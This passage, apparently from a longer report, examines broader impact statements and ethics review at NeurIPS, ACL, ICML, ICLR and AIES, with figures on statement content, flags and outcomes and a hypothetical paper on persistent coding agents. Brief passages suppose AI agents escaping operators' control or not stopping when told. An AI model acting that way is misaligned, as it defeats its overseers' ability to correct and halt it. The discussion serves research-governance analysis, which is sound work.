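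The committee was much blunter about software that claims to detect AI-written text, which schools wanted for catching cheating and employers wanted for screening job applications. In October 2023 ACM published the committee's statement that nobody could reliably detect AI-generated text or images, along with its advice that all institutions hold off deploying systems that automatically reject material as AI-generated. The committee could be this direct because anyone could test a detector and count its mistakes.

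## What did authors write when NeurIPS required broader impact statements?

Most authors wrote a short paragraph. In 2020 NeurIPS required every submitted paper to discuss how the work might affect society, for better and for worse, and the statements in accepted papers averaged 169 words. Authors often mentioned efficiency, bias and privacy. Nobody seems to have counted how many statements raised catastrophic risk or loss of control, but the closest evidence suggests that very few did. NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate statement after one year, and about two-thirds of the next year's papers did not discuss effects on society.

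### The proposal behind the rule

The idea came from *It's Time to Do Something*, which Hecht, Wilcox and ten other computer scientists wrote for ACM's Future of Computing Academy in March 2018. They complained that computer scientists described only the benefits of their research, and compared this to doctors writing about what a treatment cures while ignoring its side effects.

Hecht and colleagues wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals discuss all reasonable effects, good and bad, with supporting evidence, because authors have to satisfy reviewers. For example, a researcher who automated a common task would have to consider the people who do that task for a living, and a researcher who improved the generation of fake audio and video would have to consider privacy and democratic debate.

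Hecht and colleagues suggested a simple first test of what was "reasonable", which was that authors should address any harm relevant to their paper that had received significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply, but it would miss any danger journalists hadn't yet heard of, and researchers who develop a new method may be the first people able to notice such a danger. The harms they named were nearly all near-term, including lost jobs, very low pay for online piecework and blockchains' energy use.

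They did not want conferences to reject papers that would do more harm than good. Instead, they thought a researcher who kept choosing harmful projects should find it hard to get a job or a promotion, as a plagiarist does. They were stricter about grants, because taxpayers should not have to fund research that would hurt them.

Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, so they can't refuse to predict harms. This is a good reply to an author who claims that a new algorithm will improve medicine, but a weaker one to an author who has proved a theorem and claimed no benefits. Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to copy stock phrases, but thought that even this would be better than writing nothing.

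### What NeurIPS required in 2020

The 2020 program chairs adopted a version of the proposal. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", including ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and told authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

NeurIPS (2020) told authors that every submission needed the section, but that they could write that it was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or general enough that they foresaw no particular application. It supplied a sentence for theoretical papers: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". It suggested that other authors describe the possible benefits, the possible harms and what might happen if the system failed.

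Reviewers had to check whether authors had adequately addressed broader impact, but NeurIPS promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement. The chairs could still reject a paper on ethical grounds, for example if its main purpose was to cause injury, and they appointed ethics reviewers to advise on such cases.

The exemption for general work was a poor fit for catastrophic risk. A better way to train neural networks may have no particular application because developers can use it for almost anything, including the most capable and dangerous systems. Under the 2020 rule, a paper on a training method that might improve every future AI system could meet the requirement with one sentence, although a paper on a program that reads X-rays had to describe the program's effects.

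NeurIPS gave little guidance of its own but linked to advice from Hecht and to a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Leike, known for his work on AI safety, and Allan Dafoe, known for his work on AI governance, helped write the guide, so people with a professional interest in catastrophic risk had some part in the advice authors received.

### How much authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) provides the fullest record. It published a dataset of the statements extracted from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings, along with each paper's subject and the names and locations of its authors' institutions. The dataset doesn't include statements from rejected papers.

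To find out how many authors had opted out, the team assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a real attempt, then read and classified the 361 shorter ones. Some were hard to classify, such as a remark that a method "brings risk" with no explanation. They counted 185 opt-outs, or about 10% of papers.

Subject made a large difference:

| Main subject of paper | Opted out | Average length (words) |
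|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement, even though NeurIPS had told theorists they could skip it. Either many theorists thought their work had consequences, or they decided that writing a few sentences was safer than omitting the statement.

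Employers and regions made less difference. Academic teams opted out in 11% of cases, mixed teams from universities and companies in 9%, and teams from companies alone in 7%, though the last figure rests on only eight papers. The rates were 9% for North America, 12% for Europe and 11% for Asia. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 words in papers by authors in China. Ashurst and colleagues thought attitudes to ethics might explain this gap, but also noted that papers had to be in English, which probably accounts for some of it.

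Two-thirds of the 1,898 papers had an author in North America and only three had one in Africa, so the authors were not representative of the people their work might affect. Nearly 39% of the papers had at least one author from industry.

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" to test whether authors were willing to discuss harms, and found an average of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. They called this a crude measure, and it probably understates how much the statements favoured benefits over harms. A claim that a method could help doctors may contain no synonym for "positive", while a sentence that dismisses "negative effects" as unlikely could still add to the negative count. Synonyms for "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms for "limitation", at 1.3 and 0.6 per statement.

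### What authors wrote about

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read the statements themselves, because word counts can't show what an author was arguing. They went in random order, grouped passages by theme, and stopped after 300 statements, when further ones were adding little new.

Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of statements. Bias appeared in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and employment in 6%. The media also appeared in 6%, mostly in connection with misinformation.

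Efficiency came up most often, which is surprising for an exercise about society. Some authors connected it to people's lives, for instance by noting that a more efficient method would use less energy or let small laboratories do work that only large companies could afford. Others reported only that their method was faster, without saying why that was good. Authors treated accuracy and the ability to generalise to new tasks in much the same way.

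Nanayakkara and colleagues also described how authors played down harms. Some listed only benefits or denied that their work could hurt anyone. Others wrote a paragraph on benefits and added a brief warning at the end. One team closed by noting that any reinforcement learning method, which trains a system by trial and error, might have military uses and that theirs was "no exception". Another argued that its method only improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to make misuse easier.

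Some authors suggested remedies. About 21% recommended ways to use AI safely or more effectively, such as having a person check a medical system's output. About 24% said who should act, whether researchers, companies or policymakers. But authors mostly reflected on finished work, and Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that the statements had probably been written near the end of projects. This was partly unavoidable because many projects were already well advanced when NeurIPS announced the rule.

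### How often did catastrophic risk come up?

None of these studies reports a count for catastrophic risk, loss of control or AGI. Ashurst and colleagues found the word "safety" 202 times in the 1,898 statements, compared with 403 for "privacy" and 641 for "bias" and "biases" together. Many uses of "safety" presumably concerned ordinary accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading a road sign. "Extinction" and "catastrophe" are not among the 30 most common words about effects on society, but a word could have appeared 200 times and still missed that list.

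The themes that Nanayakkara and colleagues reported are better evidence of how many statements discussed losing control of AI. One theme, making technology available to more people, appeared in only 17 of their 300 statements. If as many had discussed loss of control, the researchers would very likely have reported that too. The true share was therefore probably below 6%, and it may have been close to zero. Searching the open dataset would give a firmer answer. Only about 10% of statements discussed when effects might arrive, and those rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones.

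In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) read 231 statements from the 2021 conference. In 33 of them, authors warned about malicious users, typically ones who would make fake videos, spread false news or spy on people. Liu and colleagues also cite a paper whose authors wrote that their work could help someone develop biochemical weapons. They remarked that authors repeated a small list of misuses that differed widely in severity.

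The longest statement of 2020, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis. One author, Dario Amodei, had led the 2016 paper on AI accidents that IEEE's committee drew on, but according to Ashurst and colleagues, the detailed discussions were about misuse, fairness and energy use. That focus was sensible for GPT-3, which only produced text and could not escape human control.

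The same reasoning would excuse almost any single paper, which is a weakness of the whole approach. Catastrophic risk comes mostly from the field's overall progress, and each paper adds a little to that. If each of the 1,898 papers made AI systems 0.1% more capable on some scale, every author could truthfully write that the paper changed almost nothing, yet together the papers would make the systems more than six times as capable. The team that called its work a mere improvement on existing methods may have been right about its own paper, but NeurIPS didn't require anyone to write about the papers' combined effect.

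The organisers also seem to have had other problems in mind. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, the 2019 organisers had suggested at a town hall that authors might soon have to report their models' carbon footprints. Ofer's post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to…* drew attention to the new rule on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about superintelligence. One reader, Wei Dai, treated the rule as an instance of "wokeness" rather than a step towards preventing catastrophe, and wondered whether wokeness would eventually lead to a more enlightened morality or collapse after doing a lot of damage.

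### What researchers thought of the exercise

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers recruited through email lists, Slack channels and social media. Of these, 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

The great majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 of the 37 wrote it without help from outside the team. Almost half didn't find it difficult. More than three-quarters believed that the statements had no influence on decisions, and nearly 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would assess them. Yet 16 of the 37 were confident that theirs met the requirement, perhaps because they expected nobody to look closely.

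Some respondents complained that the task was pure speculation. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", one wrote. Another called it one more burden on overworked researchers, and several felt unqualified to do it. Fifty-six percent thought "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement. Some supporters valued thinking about impact more than the written statement, and one wrote that the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

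The complaint about fiction is fair from a theorist whose result might have no use for thirty years, but weaker from someone who has built a system that imitates voices, because fraud is an obvious use for it. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked respondents what would have helped, the most popular request was a modest one, with 92% wanting examples of good statements.

### Mixed messages

In *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University and one of Nanayakkara's co-authors, tried to work out from the official documents what NeurIPS wanted (Hullman, 2020). She supported the aim of making computer scientists think about harm, but she found the instructions puzzling and thought they gave authors a reason to keep quiet.

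She argued that an honest statement could indirectly get a paper rejected. NeurIPS had promised not to reject a paper because of its statement, but reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and those concerns could lead to rejection. For example, an author might know that a new method for recognising people by their walk would suit a police state. If the reviewers hadn't thought of this, they would learn it from an honest statement. They could then flag the research itself, and the chairs could reject the paper without breaking the promise. The author would therefore be slightly safer writing about something else, such as battery life.

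In practice the risk of rejection on ethical grounds was small, since the chairs sent only 13 papers to the ethics reviewers and rejected four of them. But authors did not know that when they wrote their statements. The rules remained confusing afterwards. Liu and colleagues, including Hullman, later wrote that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020, although the call for papers allowed it and the chairs had done it.

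Hullman also disliked hearing supporters call the rule a big experiment. She could not tell whether they valued reflection for its own sake or wanted the information so that others could decide which technologies to pursue. An author would reasonably want to know, because admitting possible harms in print might end a line of research, a risk that private reflection does not carry. About 9% of submissions had no statement. The chairs rejected none of them for this, but required accepted papers to include one in the final version.

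### The arguments of Prunkl and colleagues

Prunkl and colleagues, including Leike and Dafoe, made the most careful case for and against the requirement. They did not single out catastrophic risk, and most of their arguments apply to harms of any size.

They argued in the rule's favour that researchers know the technical limits of their own work and can warn about problems early. Laws usually come long after a technology does, so a warning at publication could give officials more time. Thinking about harm might also lead authors to change what they worked on next. A large collection of statements could help policymakers by showing where researchers agreed about a danger, and could also show where researchers disagreed and needed to talk.

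Their arguments against the rule began with the difficulty of forecasting the effects of technology, which is very hard even for social scientists who specialise in it. Most computer scientists have no training in it. They compared the rule to asking ethicists to write about whether a computer could feasibly carry out a definition of fairness. They also argued that weak statements might teach researchers to treat ethics as a box to tick, and that authors at companies might play down risks that threatened their employers' profits or invited lawsuits. Readers might feel falsely secure if authors left out the worst risks.

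Ashurst and colleagues later found evidence for some of the hopes and some of the fears. Many authors made an effort and a few were very thorough, but many statements were thin and some ignored harms altogether. For catastrophic risk, the most worrying of these problems is the false sense of security. NeurIPS asked authors about the effects of their own papers, so an author could be very worried about AI as a whole and still have nothing to report. Someone who read all 1,898 statements and found almost nothing about loss of control might wrongly conclude that experts saw no danger.

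Prunkl and colleagues wanted NeurIPS to explain the purpose of the statements and how reviewers would judge them, provide examples, and offer prizes for the best statements. They also suggested bringing in outside experts and finding ways to protect candid authors from legal trouble. They did not think success was guaranteed, and wrote that any conference should keep such a rule only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

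### Why NeurIPS dropped the separate statement

New program chairs took over for 2021. They had read authors' feedback and followed *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, a workshop that Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) organised at the 2020 conference. One of the organisers was Stuart Russell, who had helped write the research priorities that followed the Puerto Rico meeting. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) reported in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it.

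The chairs therefore replaced the compulsory section with a question in a new paper checklist, which also covered topics like data and reproducibility. Authors had to say whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, but they could answer no, and reviewers were not supposed to reject a paper for that. They could discuss harms anywhere in the paper. The chairs also promised to tell reviewers to reward candour, which partly met Hullman's objection.

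The chairs described the 2020 rule as a huge step forward, and NeurIPS (2021) later presented the checklist as a way of consolidating the same effort. Ashurst and colleagues suspected that hostility from researchers had contributed to the switch, which is plausible because the chairs cited authors' feedback as one of their reasons.

In 2020 the statement did not count toward the page limit. After the change in 2021, any discussion of harm did, so it took space from the rest of the paper. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts in the extra space, but authors could still fill the page with another experiment.

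Liu and colleagues searched the 2021 papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. The year before, about 90% of papers had a statement that went beyond an opt-out. The search could have missed discussions that used other words, but the team read a dozen of the papers it didn't flag and found no real discussion in any of them. The median length of statements in the main text was 113 words, down from 136. In the sample that the team read closely, 11% of statements proposed a way to reduce a harm and 2% described one that the authors had already put into practice.

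The fall from 90% to 33% suggests that most of the 2020 authors wrote statements because they had to. The requirement may still have been useful, because some people who would never have volunteered a statement may have learned something from writing one. But a practice that depends so heavily on compulsion can disappear as soon as the organisers change their minds.

The separate statement later returned at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another major AI conference. ICML gave authors with little to say a ready-made text stating that there were "many potential societal consequences" but that none needed highlighting. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Hullman (2024) joked that she would expect authors to be thinking this anyway. It is hard to see what a reader could learn from the text, although Hecht and colleagues had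 thought that even stock phrases would be better than silence.

Hullman suggested that authors cite existing criticism of similar technologies in the related work section. Authors already knew how to cite earlier work, and critics had less reason than authors to hide problems. One commenter replied that authors would copy the same few citations from paper to paper, including bad ones, and that truly new work might have no critics yet. The idea has one clear advantage for catastrophic risk, which is that a researcher who has never thought about loss of control could start from the work of people who have studied it for years instead of having to invent an opinion.

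## How does ethics review at machine learning conferences work?

A reviewer who sees a serious ethical problem in a paper can flag it. Volunteer ethics reviewers with relevant expertise then advise the authors and the other reviewers, but they can't reject the paper. NeurIPS has published the most about its process. Its ethics reviewers mostly ask authors to discuss the problem, and the conference has rejected few papers on ethical grounds in the years for which it has reported outcomes. Reviewers are reasonably good at noticing data collected without consent, underpaid workers and obvious misuse. A paper that made AI more dangerous only by making it more capable would probably pass the process.

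### From checklist to decision at NeurIPS in 2026

Authors begin by answering 16 questions in a checklist at the end of their paper. NeurIPS (2026) rejects any paper without one. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, with a sentence or two of justification. Most of the questions are about the science, such as whether others could repeat the experiments. Authors must also state whether they followed the conference's Code of Ethics, whether the paper discusses good and bad effects on society, and whether they put safeguards on any risky model or dataset they are releasing. As in 2021, a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, but the answers are published with the paper, which gives authors a reason to answer carefully.

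The paper's ordinary reviewers then assess it using a form that lists eight kinds of major ethical concern: human subjects, privacy and consent, data quality, safety and security, discrimination, deception and harassment, environmental impact, and human rights. A reviewer who needs an expert's opinion ticks the relevant box. If the problem is already clear, as with a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, the reviewer raises it directly with the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews and recommends a decision.

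NeurIPS asks reviewers to request an ethics review only for a concern that would justify rejecting the paper if it proved correct. It also asks them not to lower the paper's score while the review is pending, presumably so that an unproven concern doesn't count against the paper.

Ethics reviewers volunteer through an online form and take up to five papers each. In 2026 most had two weeks in July to do their reviews, with a later period for emergencies (NeurIPS, 2026). Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), they confirm or dismiss the flagged concern, look for others, and judge whether the authors have done enough about them. Authors don't have to eliminate a risk. For example, researchers submitting a voice-cloning paper might only have to discuss fraud and restrict access to their model.

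The authors can reply, and the area chair weighs the ethics reviews alongside the regular ones. The program chairs can reject a paper for a gross violation of the Code. NeurIPS says this is rare, and in past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of accepted papers but lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews. This protects them from public attacks over an accusation that may be wrong. It also means other researchers seldom learn how the conference judged a difficult case, so NeurIPS can't easily build up precedents as a court does.

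### What the Code of Ethics covers

Part of the Code covers how researchers work. They must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, seek consent when they collect data about real people, and avoid datasets that their creators have withdrawn. The rest covers effects on society. Authors should consider whether their technology could injure or kill people through direct use, side effects or misuse, and whether it could cause serious accidents.

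This wording is broad enough to include some catastrophes. It clearly covers a model that could help design a pathogen, and NeurIPS lists a paper on the misuse of drug-discovery AI as further reading, along with an overview of AI safety. But the Code does not mention loss of control. It also covers what an author can foresee about one technology, so it suits a pathogen-design tool much better than a small general improvement to AI.

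Two of its provisions conflict when research is dangerous. Authors should disclose enough for others to reproduce their results, and they should release high-risk models only with safeguards. Safeguards on a released model do little good if the paper explains how to train another model without them.

### How the process grew

The 2020 process was a small pilot in which ethics advisers saw only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. In 2021 NeurIPS published ethics guidelines, introduced the checklist and sent all flagged papers to ethics reviewers, whether or not they were likely to be accepted. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive", and thought that researchers who submitted weak papers could learn from them too. NeurIPS released a provisional Code of Ethics in 2022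 and adopted it in April 2023.

| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 sent to advisers | about 0.1% | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 265 (main track) | 2.9% | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 474 | 4.4% | Reported only for dataset papers |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | None reported |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.5% | None reported |

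The figures for 2024 come from NeurIPS (2024), which also counted 377 ethics reviewers. No total for 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. The 2022 total is uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) counted 500 papers, 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets and benchmarks track, but NeurIPS (2023) later gave a preliminary count of 474.

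All eight papers accepted conditionally in 2021 eventually appeared. The chairs rejected a ninth paper because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final-version deadline. The datasets track, which joined the process late that year, rejected one more paper partly for ethical reasons.

Datasets cause a disproportionate share of ethics problems because they often contain information about real people. In 2022, ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 of the 81 flagged dataset papers. Luccioni and her fellow chairs classed the problems as minor in two papers and serious in 25. They recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for the other four, but left the decision to the track's organizers.

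### How reliable are the flags?

As an experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so they agreed more often than chance would predict. Still, 39 of the 42 flagged papers were flagged by only one committee.

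The ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another. Figures from Bengio and colleagues imply that when two of them read the same paper, both found an ethical problem about 39% of the time, neither did about 35% of the time, and only one did the rest of the time. They mostly dealt with familiar subjects such as bias and privacy. They would probably agree even less about loss of control, which is less familiar and more disputed.

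Reviewers mistakenly flagged some papers for badly presented results or for plagiarism, which other officials handle. They also missed papers that used withdrawn datasets or generated faces and voices, which the chairs found only by searching for keywords late in the process. Such searches work for problems the organisers already know about. The chairs could have searched for work on self-improving systems in the same way, but their published accounts don't mention doing so.

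Reviewers flagged more than 112 main-track NeurIPS papers in 2022 without giving any reason, according to Luccioni and colleagues. The 2023 form required reviewers to name at least one area of concern, and flags for discrimination, bias or unfairness rose from 47 to 122. NeurIPS reported that the rate of these flags had nearly tripled, but its 2023 percentages seem to be calculated from the previous year's total. With the correct total, the share of flagged papers with this concern rose from 13% to 31%, and some of that increase must have come from the new form. The category closest to catastrophic risk, "inappropriate potential applications and impact", received 76 flags, but it also covered ordinary human rights concerns.

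### Who did authors and ethics reviewers hold responsible?

Liu and colleagues read 231 impact statements, a random 30% of those they had found. They also read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. The ethics reviews of another 215 papers stayed private because NeurIPS had rejected those papers, so the public reviews may not be typical.

Authors often attributed the danger to things outside their control. In 41 statements, they warned that people might apply a method in the wrong setting or to the wrong task. Some told "practitioners" to be careful without explaining how, and others left the problem to future research. In 18 statements, authors wrote that theoretical work had no effects on society. More than a third of the statements discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about harms.

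Many authors also argued that their paper raised no problems beyond those of its subfield. One team working on clustering, which sorts data into groups, accepted that clustering methods in general could be unfair or invade privacy, but did not expect their own paper to add to the harm.

Ethics reviewers sometimes accepted this defence. In 14 of the 96 reviews, they described a paper's problem as part of a larger one. One reviewer thought the possible misuse of an image generator should not prevent publication because other types of generator could be misused in the same way. Another excused the use of questionable datasets on the grounds that they were well established and no single team should have to answer for them. But a reviewer of a paper on machine learning with health data wanted its authors to address the known privacy problems of such systems, even though the authors had not created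 those problems.

As with the 2020 statements, the excuse may be fair to each author and still leave nobody responsible for the field's combined effect. At least one team of authors came close to addressing loss of control. They discussed agents whose goals don't match people's, and suggested using human preference data to adjust and filter the agents before deployment.

When ethics reviewers recommended changes, they usually wanted more text. They asked authors to add something in 64 reviews and to remove something in only six. In about half the reviews, they recommended that authors identify or discuss a problem, and in about a quarter they recommended steps to reduce it. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. This is encouraging, though a request to add text is easy to accept.

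Liu and colleagues worried that writing about harms they couldn't control could strengthen researchers' belief that they weren't responsible. They advised authors to state whether a harm was specific to the paper or common to its subfield, and to consider what could go wrong when well-meaning people used the work. The second suggestion is especially relevant to loss of control over AI systems, which well-meaning people could easily cause.

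### The rules at ACL, ICML and ICLR

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a professional society for research on computers and human language, runs several conferences through a shared service called ACL Rolling Review. Authors who submit papers there also complete a checklist, based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that that year's EMNLP conference and later ACL conferences would publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper.

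ACL's ethics chairs screen the flags before assigning reviewers. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) records that the chairs sent 75 of 391 flagged papers for a full ethics review. The committee reached decisions on 56: one had no issues, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major issues, and four deserved rejection. The screening removed many mistaken flags, a problem that had wasted reviewers' time at NeurIPS. For 2025, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set a target of at least 150 active ethics reviewers.

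ACL's test for ethical issues is poorly suited to catastrophic risk. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research in the field. This works when one team behaves worse than its peers, such as by publishing private messages. But if most laboratories are trying to build more autonomous systems, a paper that helps them is within the norms, however dangerous that effort may be. Under the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, reviewers use the same test to decide what to flag for ethics review.

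Authors who use ICML's standard sentence for impact statements have to do slightly less than those who complete the NeurIPS checklist, which requires a written reason from anyone who has not discussed societal impact. ICML divides its rules on conduct among several documents. Its *Peer-review Ethics* covers offences such as collusion between authors and reviewers, and a separate policy covers the ethics of the research.

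The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning meeting, drew partly on AAAI's code of ethics for its own, and AAAI had adapted its code from ACM's. This history comes from ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), which the European conference drafted in February 2026 using ICLR's code as a model. ACM left out principles specific to AI because its code was for everyone in computing, but that reason doesn't apply to a conference where nearly everyone works on AI.

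### A paper on better agents

Suppose a team invents a training method that lets an AI agent work on a programming task for three days without help, where earlier agents got stuck after one day. The agent learns to notice and fix its own mistakes. The team trained it on openly licensed code, used no human subjects, and tested it on ordinary software projects.

This could matter for catastrophic risk in several ways. An agent that keeps going for days could carry out more of a cyberattack, or do more of the research needed to build its successor. People would also check its work less often. The NeurIPS checklist would deal with the paper roughly as follows:

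| Subject of question | Problems it could reveal | Dangers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and limitations | Exaggerated results, tasks the agent fails | Harm from an agent that succeeds |
| Reproducibility, code and data | Details missing from the experiments | Others using those details to build the agent |
| Code of Ethics | Underpaid workers, withdrawn datasets | Gradual loss of control |
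| Broader impacts | A direct path to a harmful use | Effects of a generic method |
| Safeguards | A risky model released without restrictions | A method others can apply to stronger models |
| Licences and human subjects | Copied code, missing consent | Everything that happens after publication |

The question on broader impacts comes closest. In its guidance, NeurIPS tells authors to point out any direct path to a harmful application, but they needn't mention that a generic algorithm for training neural networks could help people make deepfakes faster. By the same reasoning, the team needn't mention that its method could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. This exemption keeps thousands of papers from containing the same paragraph, but it has the same drawback as the 2020 exemption for general work.

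Thoughtful authors could still raise loss of control. NeurIPS asks authors to consider harms when a technology works correctly, when it gives incorrect results and when someone misuses it, and an agent escaping its operators' control could fit any of these. But the examples NeurIPS gives are disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, unfairness, privacy and security, and a hurried author would probably choose from that list.

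A reviewer worried about the paper could tick "safety and security", but under the 2026 rules should do so only if the concern would justify rejection. Few reviewers would reject a good paper because it made agents more persistent, and accepting it might well be right, since the method could also speed up medical research and another team might publish it a month later. The box would probably stay unticked, and no ethics reviewer would see the paper.

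If somebody did flag the paper, the ethics reviewer would most likely ask for another paragraph. Nothing in the rules prevents the reviewer from asking for something more useful, such as a test of whether the agent still stops when told to after two days of work. The test would take the team little effort, and readers would learn more from the result than from a general warning about misuse.

### The proposal for existential-risk analysis

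In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a more direct approach, a worksheet for authors to attach to their papers. Its questions cover how the work might reduce existential risk from advanced AI and whether it would also make AI more capable in general. Existential risk, or "x-risk", is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

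They cared particularly about the balance between safety and capability. A method that makes a model more honest without making it better at other tasks is a clear gain for safety. If the method also makes the model much better at everything else, the overall effect is harder to judge. The imaginary team would have to admit that its method improved general capability and did nothing obvious for safety. It could complete the NeurIPS checklist without mentioning this.

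One objection is that the answers would be speculation. Authors complained about this in 2020, when NeurIPS asked only about effects on society, and extinction is harder to predict than job losses. This is a strong objection to asking for probabilities, but a weaker one to asking whether a method makes an agent easier or harder to correct, which a team can partly test.

Filling out the worksheet would also take a lot of time. At only an hour per paper, the submissions to NeurIPS in 2025 would have required more than ten years of full-time work. Much of that work would be pointless, because many papers, such as those on forecasting rainfall, have little to do with extinction. A conference could require the analysis only for papers on general capabilities or autonomous agents, but authors would then argue about which papers those were.

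Authors' incentives are a harder problem. Hullman's worry that candour could attract a flag applies here too, and an author who describes ordinary engineering as safety research may gain some credit. Reviewers could challenge such claims, but most have no training in the subject and already have too much to read. Authors would be more likely to answer honestly if the conference promised not to hold their answers against a paper, as NeurIPS already does for candour about limitations.

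No major machine learning conference seems to require the analysis, and none of the 16 questions in the 2026 NeurIPS checklist mentions existential risk.

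## Did the AI, Ethics, and Society conference bring the two groups of researchers together?

The conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) brought the two groups together only briefly. It began in 2018 with sponsors, reviewers and topics from both groups, then grew into a conference mostly about near-term harms. One group, usually called AI ethics researchers, studies fairness, accountability and the effects of AI on society. The other, AI safety researchers, works on making systems reliable and controllable, and includes many of the people who worry about catastrophic risk. Two large studies suggest that researchers in each group mostly write papers with one another and seldom discuss the other group's work.

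### How AAAI and ACM founded AIES

ACM's special interest group on AI, SIGAI, announced the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES) in 2017. In the call for papers, reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *New Conference*, the organisers argued that addressing worries about biased data, lost jobs, regulation and value alignment required experts from many disciplines. They wrote that AAAI and ACM had "joined forces" to address these issues scientifically, but didn't explain why it took two societies. It may have been partly because the two were used to working together. Koenig, Das and colleagues (2017), in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*, describe a job fair and a doctoral consortium that SIGAI and AAAI already ran together at AAAI's main conference. SIGAI had also recently appointed two ethics officers, both of whom worked on the first AIES.

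The conference's call for papers listed twelve topics, including "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" alongside fairness, law and the effect of AI on the workforce. It therefore invited researchers worried about superintelligence as clearly as those worried about biased loan decisions.

The funding was mixed too. *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) lists six sponsors. Two, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, were concerned with catastrophic risk. The others were IBM, DeepMind's ethics group, the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University. An economist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a computer scientist chaired the programme. Stuart Russell helped review the papers, as did Bart Selman and Milind Tambe, who had both served on the AAAI panel of 2008–09. The head of an American Civil Liberties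 Union branch gave a talk on civil rights.

The conference opened with a public panel titled "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The description under that title covered bias, regulation, jobs and value alignment, but did not mention superhuman intelligence. Registration sold out at just over 300 people, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

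### What the papers were about

AIES grew from 162 submissions and 61 accepted papers in 2018 to 748 submissions and 238 accepted papers in 2025, according to AIES's *Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2025).

No published analysis seems to count how many AIES papers dealt with catastrophic risk, but their titles give a rough idea. The table below covers the 32 papers presented as talks in 2018 and all but two of the papers accepted in 2025. It leaves out student posters.

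| What the title suggests | 2018 (32 titles) | 2025 (236 titles) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly about loss of control | 1 | 1 |
| Possibly related to catastrophic risk | 3 | 5 |
| Names bias, fairness or discrimination by an AI system | 4 | about 37 |

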